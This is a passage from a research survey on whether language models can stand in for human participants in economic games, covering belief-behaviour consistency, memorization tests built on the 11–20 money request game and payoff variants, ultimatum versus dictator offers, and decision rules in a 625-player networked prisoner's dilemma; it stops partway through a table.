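Models also fail to act on their stated beliefs, though not necessarily in the same situations as people. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, tested this in the trust game with Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Gemma 2 27B. They asked each model how much money trustors would send depending on traits such as age or level of education, then had the same model play the trustor with 50 personas.

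For each trait, Mannekote and colleagues compared each model's predicted ranking of the groups with the ranking in its play. The median rank correlation was 0.83 for Gemma, 0.50 for the larger Llama and 0 for the smaller Llama. These medians are rough because they cover only nine traits, and for a trait with two groups, such as US citizenship, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The models also predicted much larger differences between groups than appeared in their play.

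Putting a model's own beliefs into its prompt raised the correlation between beliefs and play from 0.50 to 0.80 for the larger Llama and from 0.40 to 1.00 for the smaller one, but lowered it from 0.40 to about zero for Gemma. When the researchers changed the beliefs slightly before putting them in the prompt, all three models followed them less well than they had followed their own beliefs when the prompt didn't include them. A researcher who corrects a model's faulty strategy therefore can't assume that the model will play the corrected version. However, a belief that older people send more is harder to act on than a rule such as "reject anything under $0.40", and Sreedhar and Chilton's separate agents did follow their rules.

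The models were also less consistent when forecasting further ahead. When a model forecast how much it would send to a trustee who always returned the same amount, its errors mostly grew as the forecast went from one round ahead to six. A model's plan for a long game may therefore predict its play less accurately than its plan for the next round.

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B play repeated two-action games against an opponent who chose each action with a fixed probability. Simple statistical models called probes, trained on the language models' internal activity, estimated the opponent's strategy more accurately than the language models did when asked. In about 95% of games, the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the language model's own play. Writing the estimates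 into the prompt changed the models' choices considerably but did not reliably raise their earnings.

The 95% can't be compared with the human failure rate of almost half. It counts every game in which the model could have earned more on average, however little, while the human figure counts choices that were not the best response. To compare models with people, a researcher would have to give both the same games, ask both for their beliefs and score their choices the same way.

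Stronger models seem to be more consistent. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability that a patient had a disease and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability contains everything the model used, knowing the decision as well should not help predict whether the patient is ill. It did help, but only a little for the strongest models. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) also finds that stated probabilities are relatively good measures of a model's beliefs, especially for highly capable models. Neither result comes from games against other players. If the trend holds there too, newer models will pass consistency checks more easily and may be more consistent than the people they stand in for.

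Yamin and colleagues' use of separate conversations also suggests a stricter test of written strategies. Sreedhar and Chilton's agents had their strategies in memory when they played, so their perfect record of following them may show only that they could follow written instructions. To find out whether a strategy describes how the model would play without seeing it, a researcher can ask for the strategy in one conversation and run the game in another with the same persona. Any agreement between the two cannot then come from the model rereading its plan.

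### Training models to stay in character

Developers can also train a model to be more consistent. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied simulated patients, students and conversation partners in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*. Simulated patients with depression, for example, tended to become cheerful after a few exchanges with a therapist. A Llama model judged whether each line of dialogue fitted the persona, whether it contradicted an earlier line, and whether the conversation still supported the same answers to questions about the character. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score well on the first measure. Its average score rose by 58.5% in open conversation, 37.6% in the therapy conversations and 20.6% in the lessons.

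The measure used for training was also the main measure of success, which tends to make the result look better than it is. Human raters also found the trained model more consistent, but they agreed with one another only about 70% of the time, so fit with a persona is partly a matter of opinion. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that real people change their minds, and that their method may penalize justified changes.

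In economic games, researchers are often studying exactly such changes. A conditional cooperator who starts out generous and stops giving when the others do may look like a "generous" persona breaking character. A model trained to stay in character might keep contributing until the end of a public goods game, when most people have stopped. According to *CustomerSim* (2026), most other work of this kind trains fictional characters for games and role-play, where staying in character is the goal. Researchers should test whether a model trained this way still reacts to what the other players do before using it as a simulated participant.

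### How to use the checks

The strongest reason to check strategies is that some faults have nothing to do with human behaviour. A proposer who offers $1.20 out of $1, or a responder who thinks that rejecting an offer leaves the money with the proposer, has misread the rules. If a program runs the game from written strategies, a strategy that doesn't cover every situation can also stop the game halfway. Such errors are easier to spot in a written strategy than in a table of results, where a responder who misread the rules may look like one who dislikes unfair offers.

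Experimenters already check whether people understand the rules. Romero and Rosokha's participants answered twenty quiz questions and earned money for correct answers. A simulated participant can take the same quiz, and the researcher can use the same pass mark to exclude people and models. Some human inconsistency may come from confusion. In the voting experiment, more than 80% of those who said they had understood the instructions perfectly said they had kept to one strategy, compared with 63% overall.

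If a strategy is incomplete, the researcher can ask what the player would do in the missing case and save both versions. Asking "What will you offer if the responder accepts?" is safer than saying "Make your strategy more greedy", because it doesn't suggest an answer. Strategies that don't match the persona and choices that depart from the plan are better left in the data and counted, unless the researcher has removed the same kinds of people from the human sample.

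An experiment can test whether checking strategies improves the match with people. The researcher randomly assigns simulated participants to four groups. The first group plays without writing a strategy, and the second writes one and then plays. In the third group, the model rewrites any strategy that fails a check. In the fourth, it rewrites the same number of strategies, chosen at random. If the third group comes closer to the human distribution than the fourth, the gain comes from correcting faults. If both improve equally, the gain may come from having a second attempt. If the third group has fewer faulty strategies but moves further from people, as in the example of the greedy responders, the researcher should stop using the check to select or rewrite strategies.

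## Changing the game to separate recall from strategic response

A model can match human data closely or play a consistent strategy without working out its choice from the rules in the prompt. Textbooks, papers and blog posts repeatedly describe the standard games, usually with the equilibrium and often with a summary of how people play. A model trained on this text might offer 40% in the ultimatum game only because that figure is common in print. It might not match people's choices in a game without published results.

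Recall can also make a model's choices less like people's. Descriptions of the beauty contest usually give 0 as the solution, and a model that repeats it will be far below the human average of about 37. A mismatch with human choices therefore doesn't rule out memorization. Researchers have five tests for memorization, ranging from a single question to a new experiment with people.

### Asking for the instructions

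The easiest test is to ask the model for the game's instructions. Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, did this with eight models from early 2024 and two games, asking 100 times each. The models gave the beauty contest's instructions correctly 75% to 100% of the time. The 11–20 money request game measures the same kind of reasoning but dates only from 2012. Seven models never gave its instructions correctly, and Claude 3 Sonnet did so about 3% of the time.

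A correct answer shows that the training data included the game, but not that the model uses this when it plays. The researcher should also ask for the human results, since a model that can state the rules may not have learned how people chose. A wrong answer proves less, because a model may recognize a text in a prompt even if it can't produce that text from its title. Searching the web for the game doesn't settle whether the model was trained on it either. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026), which tested six models on questions from a well-known exam, concludes that web searches substantially underestimate how much closed models have memorized.

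The answer can also go out of date. Gao and colleagues published the 11–20 game's instructions with data on human choices, and they warn that a later model could memorize both.

### Renaming the game and its actions

The researcher can also remove the familiar names. In Gao and Raffo's experiment, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a choice between blue and yellow for the same points. If the model's choices change, the wording influenced them. Recall is one possible reason, but the model may also be responding to the moral tone of "cooperate" and "defect", as people may. Running both versions with people shows how much the same rewording changes their choices.

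If the choices stay the same without the famous names, they don't depend on those names. They may still depend on recall of the payoffs, because a table with 5, 3, 1 and 0 points is a familiar form of the prisoner's dilemma under any name. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* similarly distinguishes word-for-word memorization, which paraphrasing counters, from a more diffuse kind, which requires new material to detect.

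Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, replaced textbook games with random tables of payoffs. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved the textbook games perfectly. In the random games, where one player's gain was the other's loss, it came close to an equilibrium 34% of the time with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five, even when only the best of four attempts counted. Picking the action with the best worst-case payoff succeeded in 72%, 74% and 28% of these games. Adding three solved examples to the prompt lowered the model's success with two actions to 10%.

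This model seems to have recognized the textbook games without being able to solve similar ones. However, the random tables were new games rather than the old ones renamed, so more than recognition changed. Success also meant finding an equilibrium, which is different from choosing as people do.

### A little-known game

In the 11–20 game, two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20. Someone who ignores the other player asks for 20, the largest sure amount. The best reply to 20 is 19, which pays 39, and the best reply to 19 is 18. Each step of level-k reasoning therefore lowers the request by one.

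Arad and Rubinstein (2012) designed the game for this purpose and describe it in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*. Their participants were economics students at Tel Aviv University who had not studied game theory. The first two rows of the table cover the basic version, and the other rows cover two variants. All figures are percentages of players.

| Version | 11–14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
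| Basic, 108 people | 13 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 30 | 12 | 6 |
| Basic, equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Cycle, 72 people | 3 | 0 | 4 | 10 | 22 | 47 | 13 |
| Cycle, equilibrium | 0 | 25 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Costless, 53 people | 8 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 21 | 40 | 15 |
| Costless, equilibrium | 10 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

In the basic version, the most common request was 17, which corresponds to three steps of reasoning. In equilibrium, players would choose 15 or 16 half the time, but only 7% of the students did. When the students explained their choices afterwards, most of those who had requested 17, 18 or 19 described level-k reasoning, while those who had requested smaller amounts often said they had guessed. A request of 13 is therefore unlikely to reflect seven steps of reasoning.

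Gao and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions with each of eight models between February and April 2024: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus, two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Llama 3. Most models chose 19 or 20, which means one step of reasoning or none. GPT-4 chose 19 every time. GPT-3.5's requests averaged 15.5 and varied more than people's, but its explanations suggest confusion rather than deep reasoning, because they often described 12, 15 or 16 as the highest amount it could get.

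All eight distributions differed from the human one by more than chance can explain, and larger models were not consistently closer. GPT-4's Jensen–Shannon divergence from people was 0.72 bits out of a possible 1. (The published figure is 0.50 because the paper uses natural logarithms.)

GPT-4 also did not play the best reply to the students' requests. Since 30% of them asked for 18, a request of 17 earns 17 + 0.30 × 20 = 23 shekels on average, more than any other request. A request of 19 earns 20.2. GPT-4 neither reproduced the most common human choice nor exploited it, which suggests that it was not using the published results.

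Irrelevant changes to the prompt also changed the models' choices. GPT-3.5's average request was 15.5 in English, 15.1 in Spanish, 17.5 in Chinese and 18.1 in German. GPT-4's requests went from 19 in English to almost always 20 in Chinese. GPT-3.5 averaged 15.26 when told to be a "rational" player and 15.27 when told to be a "human" player. Both instructions made its choices much less varied, so it apparently treated the two roles much the same. Giving the models demographic personas that Gao and colleagues took from 143 new participants in the United States did not make their choices more varied or more human.

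### Showing the model the answers

Gao and colleagues also tried giving the models examples of human choices. When the prompt included three sample answers, the models mostly chose numbers close to them. When GPT-4 had access to Arad and Rubinstein's article, its divergence from people fell to 0.19 bits but was still significant.

The only method that worked was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a dataset that matched the 108 human choices, with reasons they reconstructed from the article. Its divergence fell from 0.72 to 0.02 bits, and its choices were no longer statistically distinguishable from people's (p = 0.34). Fine-tuning also brought GPT-3.5 close, but a detectable difference remained (p = 0.01).

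Gao and colleagues think the fine-tuned GPT-4o only mimics the data they gave it, and say the result doesn't indicate how it would behave in new situations. That is the right default reading, because the model was trained on the answers to the test. A simple check would be to have it play the two variants. If it still requested mostly 17 and 18, it would have learned the distribution for one game rather than how people respond to incentives.

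Models may also have matched people in earlier studies of famous games because they had memorized material about those games. Previous studies found that models reasoned at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, whose instructions the models could recite, but most models reasoned less deeply than people in the 11–20 game. This pattern is consistent with memorization but does not prove it, because the two games differ in more than fame. For instance, the beauty contest has a single best-known solution, while the equilibrium of the 11–20 game is a random mixture of choices that no fixed answer can reproduce.

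### Retests of the 11–20 game

Gao and colleagues repeated their experiment six months later, in October 2024. GPT-4 still always asked for 19, but Claude 3 Sonnet's average had moved from 19.99 to 19.03, about one step of reasoning. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) ran GPT-4o 1,000 times at a temperature of 1, and it asked for 19 in 87% of runs. Even at this higher temperature, its choices varied much less than people's.

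People's choices vary more between groups than the figure of 17 suggests. Manning and Horton recruited participants online for an equivalent game with numbers from 1 to 10. The most common choice was 8, which corresponds to 18, and the choices were spread more evenly than the students' choices. Gao and colleagues also found that their American participants reasoned less deeply than the Tel Aviv students. A model that stops after one step is therefore somewhat closer to the online participants than to the original 108 students, though its choices still lack variation.

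### Changing a payoff that moves human choices

Changing a game's payoffs is more informative than using a single little-known game because it tests whether the model responds to incentives. The best changes make people's likely choices, the equilibrium and a memorized answer all differ.

In the cycle version of the 11–20 game, a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. This doesn't change the equilibrium, because nobody asks for 11 in equilibrium. But it makes 20 a more attractive starting point, and the share of people asking for 19 rose from 12% to 47%. A model that plays like people should also ask for 19 more often in this version, which a model that calculates the equilibrium would have no reason to do.

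In the costless version, a player who asks for 20 receives 20, and a player who asks for anything less receives 17 plus any bonus. People stayed closer to 20 in this version, even though one might expect them to reason further when going from 19 to 16 no longer costs anything. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that neither variant increased the depth of reasoning.

The requests from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus hardly changed in either version. GPT-3.5's requests shifted towards 12 in the cycle version, where people's had moved up to 19, and were always 19 in the costless version. Claude 3 Sonnet's requests, which had nearly always been 20, moved towards 19 in both.

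In the costless version, the share of people asking for 19 or 20 rose from 18% to 55%, far more than chance would produce in samples of 108 and 53. This contradicts Gao and colleagues' claim that human choices do not change significantly there, which is their reason for counting the models' shifts as unlike people. GPT-3.5 moved in the same direction as people, although much too far. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not react at all, which is the clearer failure.

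These variants also show why the researcher should compare how choices change between versions, as well as how far simulated choices are from people's in each version. A program that always asks for 19 has a Jensen–Shannon divergence from people of 0.72 bits in the basic version, 0.40 in the costless version and 0.34 in the cycle version. It seems to become more human only because people's choices move towards 19.

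Manning and Horton built a group of simulated participants that could only recall. They told each one to always pick a certain number, and chose the proportions so that the group matched the human distribution perfectly in the basic version of the game. In both variants, the group's choices were further from people's than those of GPT-4o with no special instructions, so a single payoff change was enough to show that the group wasn't responding strategically.

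Other researchers have changed payoffs so that the published solution is wrong. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) reports that Georgousis and colleagues (2026) found that models kept playing the standard strategy after the equilibrium had changed. Zhang and Sarkar used a version of the 11–20 game with requests from 50 to 70, in which asking for two less than the opponent earns a bonus of 24 and asking for one less earns only 8. Against an opponent who asks for 70, the familiar answer of one less, 69, pays 77, while asking for 68 pays 92.

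Four newer models were told how many steps their opponent would reason, from zero to nine, so the correct reply took one to ten steps. Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro gave exactly the right number in 88% to 91% of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 49%, but was within one step in 99%. These models can therefore follow the reasoning of the 11–20 game much further than the three steps at which most people stop. The experiment had no human comparison, and it doesn't show how deeply the models reason when they aren't told how their opponent will reason.

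No payoff change can rule out recall completely, since the variant might also be in the model's training data. Arad and Rubinstein's two variants, for example, have been in print since 2012. A model might also respond correctly to the change for different reasons than people do. But someone who wants to know what happens when incentives change may not need to know the reasons, as long as the model's responses match people's over a wide enough range of changes.

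### Running new experiments with people

The only way to be sure that a model hasn't memorized human results is to collect them after the model is trained. Manning and Horton designed four new games based on the 11–20 game and registered their plans in advance. They ran all the simulated participants first, then collected choices from 955 people. For a larger test, they defined a family of 883,320 games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. Some of these games rewarded cooperation, and in others one player's gain was the other's loss.

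GPT-4o without special instructions predicted people poorly in the larger test. The researchers had fitted level-k instructions to the original students. In an average game, simulated participants with these instructions gave the actual human choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without them, and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium did.

If the data are new, a model can't recall the results, but it may still recall similar games. For example, a game with numbers from 1 to 10 is the 11–20 game with 10 subtracted from each number, and a model may recognize it. Sampling games from a large and varied family reduces this concern, because few of them resemble anything published.

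Once new results are published, later models can be trained on them. A model from late 2026 may have been trained on all the experiments in this section. Researchers who want to reuse a test should keep the human data private and switch off web search for the simulated participants. Developers' stated training cutoffs are also unreliable if later rounds of training used newer text.

### Taking away the right to refuse

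The ultimatum and dictator games also differ in their payoffs, and comparing them separates fairness from fear of rejection. The difference between a model's offers in the two games shows how much of its ultimatum offer is strategic, which can't be determined from the average offer in one game.

*Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) ran this comparison on ten models. The sum to divide ranged from 20 to 200,000 Indian rupees, and the prompt gave the player either no prior wealth or 493 rupees. Each model answered 150 times in each of the 20 conditions. The human data cover only the ultimatum game and come from an experiment by Andersen and colleagues (2011) in villages in northeast India, where the largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages.

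| Proposer | Average ultimatum offer | Offered more when the other side could refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19% | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1 | 45% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% | Yes |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% | Yes, except at the largest sum |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% | Yes |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% | No |
| GPT-4o | 34% | No |
| GPT-4 | 23% | No |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% | No |
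| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% | No |

Only five of the ten models offered more when the other player could reject the offer. GPT-4's average ultimatum offer was close to people's, but it gave even more to players who could not reject, so the risk of rejection cannot explain its offers.

People offered a smaller share as the sum at stake grew. Claude Opus 4.1's average offer was almost the same as people's, but its offers moved up and down as the sum increased. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the only model whose offers fell steadily, but it offered just 2%. Prior wealth made no significant difference to people's offers, whereas nine of the ten models offered less when they had it.

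The human average of 19% is unusually low because Andersen and colleagues wanted to observe reactions to low offers. In their instructions, they explained that a responder who wants money should accept any amount, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. Polachek and colleagues kept this passage in the ultimatum prompt and used a shorter one in the dictator prompt. The longer argument for low offers may have pushed some models' ultimatum offers below their dictator offers, whether or not those models understood that the responder could refuse. A human dictator group given the same instructions would show whether people react to the wording this way.

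Passing the test does not rule out recall either, since the gap between the two games is a famous result. In one written chain of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 refers to studies in which people reject low offers and mentions typical offers of 30% to 40%. It may respond to the right to refuse because its training data describes what happens in experiments.

A researcher could make recall harder by letting a rejection count only with probability q. At q = 1 this is the ultimatum game, and at q = 0 it is the dictator game. Suppose responders reject $2 out of $10 half the time and always accept $4. A proposer who cares only about money expects to earn

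8 × (1 − q/2)

dollars from offering $2, and 6 dollars from offering $4. Between these two offers, she should choose $4 if q is above 0.5 and $2 if it is below. A proposer who offers $4 out of generosity does so at every q. There is no well-known human figure for q = 0.3, so the researcher would need new data from people, but a model could not simply repeat the standard answer.

### Does stronger reasoning make models less human?

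If people miss the equilibrium because they stop reasoning early, models that reason further might move towards the equilibrium and away from people. Several results support this. Teo reports in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that when Kitadai and colleagues (2024) simulated ultimatum games, better reasoning brought their agents' results closer to the theoretical solution instead of the human one. In the beauty contest, Alekseenko and colleagues (2025) found that models guessed around 18 where people guess 37. *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), by Kader and Lee, repeated another set of guessing games. According to Zhang and Sarkar, its reasoning models took about three steps of reasoning, compared with fewer than two for people.

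In the 11–20 game, however, GPT-4 reasoned less deeply than people. In Polachek and colleagues' ultimatum games, newer models mostly played further from equilibrium than older ones from the same company. The average offer rose from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 38% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 23% for GPT-4 to 45% for GPT-5.1. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, offered only 4%. These models differ in much more than reasoning ability, so the comparison can't isolate its effect, but it does show that stronger models don't always play closer to equilibrium.

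The depth of reasoning also depends on the prompt. *K-Level Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 with a direct prompt took the equivalent of 0.25 steps of reasoning in a beauty contest, compared with 0.87 for undergraduates in the laboratory. When prompted to reason explicitly about what others would do, it took 1.89 steps, about as many as readers of a financial newspaper.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating "closer to equilibrium" and "better at strategy" as the same thing. In the beauty contest, a guess of 18 is closer than people's average of 37 to both the equilibrium and the winning number, about 24. In the ultimatum game, the two conflict, because a proposer who expects a purely selfish responder offers almost nothing, while one who expects a typical human offers enough to avoid rejection. DeepSeek-R1's most common offer was one rupee. GPT-5.1 offered 45% and gave less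 when the other player could not refuse, as we would expect from a proposer who accounts for the risk of human rejection. Both patterns could result from good reasoning under different assumptions about the opponent.

To test this, a researcher could run one model at several levels of reasoning effort, telling it in some runs that its opponents are ordinary people and in others that they are perfectly rational. If more reasoning lowers the model's beauty contest guesses to about 24 against people and to 0 against rational players, the model is adapting to its opponents. If the guesses fall towards 0 in both cases, stronger reasoning moves the model towards the equilibrium. The model would not reproduce the human average of 37 in either case, because the people behind that average are not all playing the best reply.

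### A preliminary result on repeated games

Repeated games are another way to tell a memorized answer from a response to what happens in the game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a working draft from June, Teo proposes that models retrieve a level of reasoning for a type of game and then keep using it. The draft tests Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in 360 combinations of settings.

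In a ten-round public goods game with 20 tokens per round, human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, and in the few cases where they fell, they fell more slowly than people's. The largest model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end, so it did react to the kind of game. But when the prompt announced the final round, it contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature, whereas people typically give less.

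The draft has one author and covers only one model family. Teo also cites a study by Affonso (2026) of 25 models in 38 games, in which models did defect in the last round. The missing last-round defection may therefore be a limitation of small, older models.

The lack of a decline is also weak evidence that the models ignored what happened in the game. When Teo told the largest model how much the others had contributed on average, its contribution rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token in that average, close to the 0.5 to 0.7 of human conditional cooperators. Among players with that slope, contributions can decline or not. If everyone starts at 10 tokens and then contributes 1 token plus 0.6 times the previous average, contributions fall from 10 to 7 to 5.2 and eventually settle at 2.5. If they instead contribute 6 tokens plus 0.6 times the average, contributions rise from 10 to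 12 to 13.2 and settle at 15. Both groups respond equally strongly to others and differ only in how much they would give if nobody else gave anything.

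## Recovering decision rules from sequences of choices

In the public goods example, we knew each group's rule and could work out how its contributions would develop. Researchers usually know only what each participant did in each round and have to infer the rule from those choices. The rule matters because two populations with the same average can react very differently when something changes.

### Same average, different forecasts

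Suppose the members of two large populations each cooperate or defect in every round. In population H, a player cooperates with probability 0.1 + 0.8x, where x is the share of the population that cooperated in the previous round. Cooperation in H settles at 50%, because x = 0.1 + 0.8x only when x = 0.5. In population M, the probability is always 0.5. If H were people and M a language model, their cooperation rates would match once H had settled.

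Now suppose that a researcher makes 20% of the players in each population permanent cooperators. In M, the other 80% still cooperate half the time, so the total rises to 60%. In H, the others respond to the extra cooperation, and the new level has to satisfy

x = 0.2 + 0.8 × (0.1 + 0.8x)

which gives x = 0.28/0.36, or about 78%. The true effect of the intervention is 28 percentage points, and a forecast based on M would put it at 10. With 20% permanent defectors instead, H would fall to 22% and M only to 40%.

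The difference takes time to appear. In the first round after the change, both populations have a cooperation rate of 60%, because the ordinary players in H are still reacting to the old rate of 50%. Cooperation in H then rises to 66%, 70% and so on. An experiment that stopped after one round would find the same effect in both populations.

Data from before the intervention may not help either. In a large population H that has settled down, x stays at 0.5, and at that point both rules predict 50%. The researcher needs rounds in which x takes other values. Small groups provide these by chance. If people play in groups of five and react to the other four members, the two rules predict these rates of cooperation:

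| Others who cooperated last round | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule H | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Rule M | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

### Conditional choice tables

A table like this one, which gives the chance of each action given what happened in the previous round, is the simplest way to show a decision rule. To build it, the researcher takes every choice after the first round, notes what the player and the others did in the round before, and calculates how often players cooperated in each case. The simulated participants' table should match the people's table cell by cell. Some cells will contain few choices, so each needs a margin of error, again based on whole groups.

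The table can also split the choices by the player's own last move, but this split is easy to misread. Suppose half the players cooperate 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time, and nobody reacts to earlier moves. Most of the players who have just cooperated belong to the first half, so in the pooled data, players cooperate 68% of the time after cooperating and only 32% of the time after defecting. Each player seems to be influenced by their own last move, but the pattern comes entirely from differences between players. Making a separate table for each player avoids this problem, if the game is long enough.

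In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) made such tables for rock-paper-scissors. After a win, a loss or a tie, a player can stay with the same move, upgrade to the move that beats it, or downgrade to the move that loses to it. Choices depended significantly on the last outcome for 36 of 90 people (40%) and in 63 of 126 runs (50%) by six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The difference could easily be due to chance.

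People and models did very differently against two simple programs. The first program stayed after a win and upgraded after a loss. On average, people finished 2.0 wins ahead of it and models finished 4.5 wins ahead. The second program downgraded after a win and stayed after a loss. People finished 6.4 wins ahead of it, while models finished 6.4 wins behind.

People may not have understood the second program any better than the models did. The best reply to it is to stay after a win and upgrade after a loss, and people already tend to repeat winning moves and drop losing ones. Someone with this habit can beat the program without learning anything about it. A good score against one opponent is therefore weak evidence of which rule a player is using, and it helps to test players against several opponents whose best replies differ.

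### Llama 4 in a network of 625 players

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM agents with people on averages, individual differences and decision rules in a single experiment. The human data came from a prisoner's dilemma that Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues published in 2012, which more than 1,200 people played on two networks. On the lattice, each of 625 players had four neighbours. On the heterogeneous network, 604 players had between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In every round, a player made one choice that applied to all neighbours. The player earned 7 points by cooperating or 10 by defecting for each neighbour who cooperated, and nothing for each neighbour who defected. In a control condition, each player's neighbours changed at random from round to round.

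The simulated players occupied the same positions in the same networks. Their options were labelled green and brown to make the game harder to recognize, and the prompt told them that their neighbours were human. Telling them this changed their behaviour substantially. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues first ran nine open-weight models from the Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and SmolLM families on the lattice, and cooperation rates differed widely. They used a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because it came closest to the human data. Since they picked it for its fit on the lattice, its average there was bound to look fairly good, so its other results are a fairer test.

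Llama 4 reproduced the general course of the human experiment. Cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, and the two networks ended at similar levels. On the lattice, the simulated and human cooperation rates correlated at 0.61 over time, but their round-to-round changes correlated at only 0.28.

The players behind these curves were less alike. The next table shows how often individual players cooperated over the whole game.

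| Network | People: mean | Llama 4: mean | People: standard deviation | Llama 4: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.368 | 0.291 | 0.170 | 0.069 |
| Heterogeneous | 0.405 | 0.314 | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.292 | 0.238 | 0.209 | 0.047 |
| Heterogeneous, changing neighbours | 0.322 | 0.361 | 0.209 | 0.089 |

On the lattice, the spread in cooperation rates was 0.069 among simulated players, compared with 0.170 among people. In a game of 50 or 60 rounds, identical players who each cooperated at random 29% of the time would have a spread of about 0.06. So there may have been almost no lasting differences between the simulated players.

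On the heterogeneous network, the simulated and human spreads were almost equal. But the simulated spread was about twice as large there as on the lattice, with both fixed and changing neighbours, while the human spread was about the same on both networks. This suggests that the simulated players differed mainly because they had different numbers of neighbours, while the differences among people came from the individuals themselves.

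Qwen3 32B also varied less than people did on the lattice, so the variance collapse was not specific to Llama 4. Describing the players as students, giving their gender or drawing each player's temperature at random made little difference. The set-up may be partly responsible, though. From the second round on, the published prompt lists only the previous round's choices and payoffs. If the agents saw nothing else, they could not respond to earlier rounds, as people can when they hold a grudge or settle into a habit.

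### How the simulated players responded to others

People's chance of cooperating depended roughly linearly on how many neighbours had just cooperated, with one line for players who had cooperated themselves and another for those who had defected. Llama 4's responses were often nonlinear and often steeper than people's. On the lattice, its response after defecting sloped the opposite way from theirs. The typical error in its probability of cooperating was 0.24 after a defection and 0.40 after a cooperation, both very large for a probability. Twenty repetitions gave consistent curves, so one unlucky run does not explain these errors.

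The published figures also show how much players' choices depended on their own last move. On the lattice, people repeated their last choice 64.0% of the time and the simulated players 57.9%. Over a long game, a player switches from cooperation to defection about as often as the reverse, so people's 36% switching rate splits into about 18% in each direction. Since people cooperated in 36.8% of rounds, they cooperated about 51% of the time after cooperating and 28% after defecting. The same calculation for Llama 4 gives 28% and 30%, so its choices hardly depended on its own last move.

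Some of the 23-point human gap reflects differences between people rather than reactions, as in the example of the players who cooperate 80% or 20% of the time. With a spread of 0.170, such differences could explain around half of the gap. The simulation did not reproduce the gap, whatever its cause.

### The null model and the random players

To judge individual differences, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a null model in which every player cooperates at random with a probability equal to the human average. They measured the Wasserstein distance between people's individual cooperation rates and those of the null model, of Llama 4, and of a mixed population in which 20% of the players chose at random with equal probability. They added the random players because some people in the original experiment may have played that way.

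| Network | Null model | Llama 4 | Llama 4 with 20% random players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 0.085 | 0.101 | 0.081 |
| Heterogeneous | 0.074 | 0.091 | 0.095 |
| Lattice, changing neighbours | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.095 |
| Heterogeneous, changing neighbours | 0.126 | 0.109 | 0.093 |

In three of the four conditions, Llama 4 alone was further from people than a null model of identical players who ignored one another. However, the null model has an advantage because it starts from the human average. On the lattice, Llama 4's lower average accounts for at least 0.077 of its 0.101 distance from people.

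On the lattice, the null model is about as far from people (0.085) as the mixed population is (0.081). Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude from this similarity that independent random behaviour could largely explain the differences between people. But if it could, the null model's distance from people would be close to zero.

Adding random players improved some results on the lattice. The mixed population's cooperation rate followed changes in the human rate more closely, its players repeated their last choice 63.3% of the time (compared with 64.0% for people), and the errors in its response to neighbours shrank. But the response after defecting still sloped in the wrong direction. On the heterogeneous network, the mixed population matched individual differences among people slightly less well.

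The study also tried other shares of random players on the lattice, and the results are a warning about the measures themselves:

| Share of random players | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
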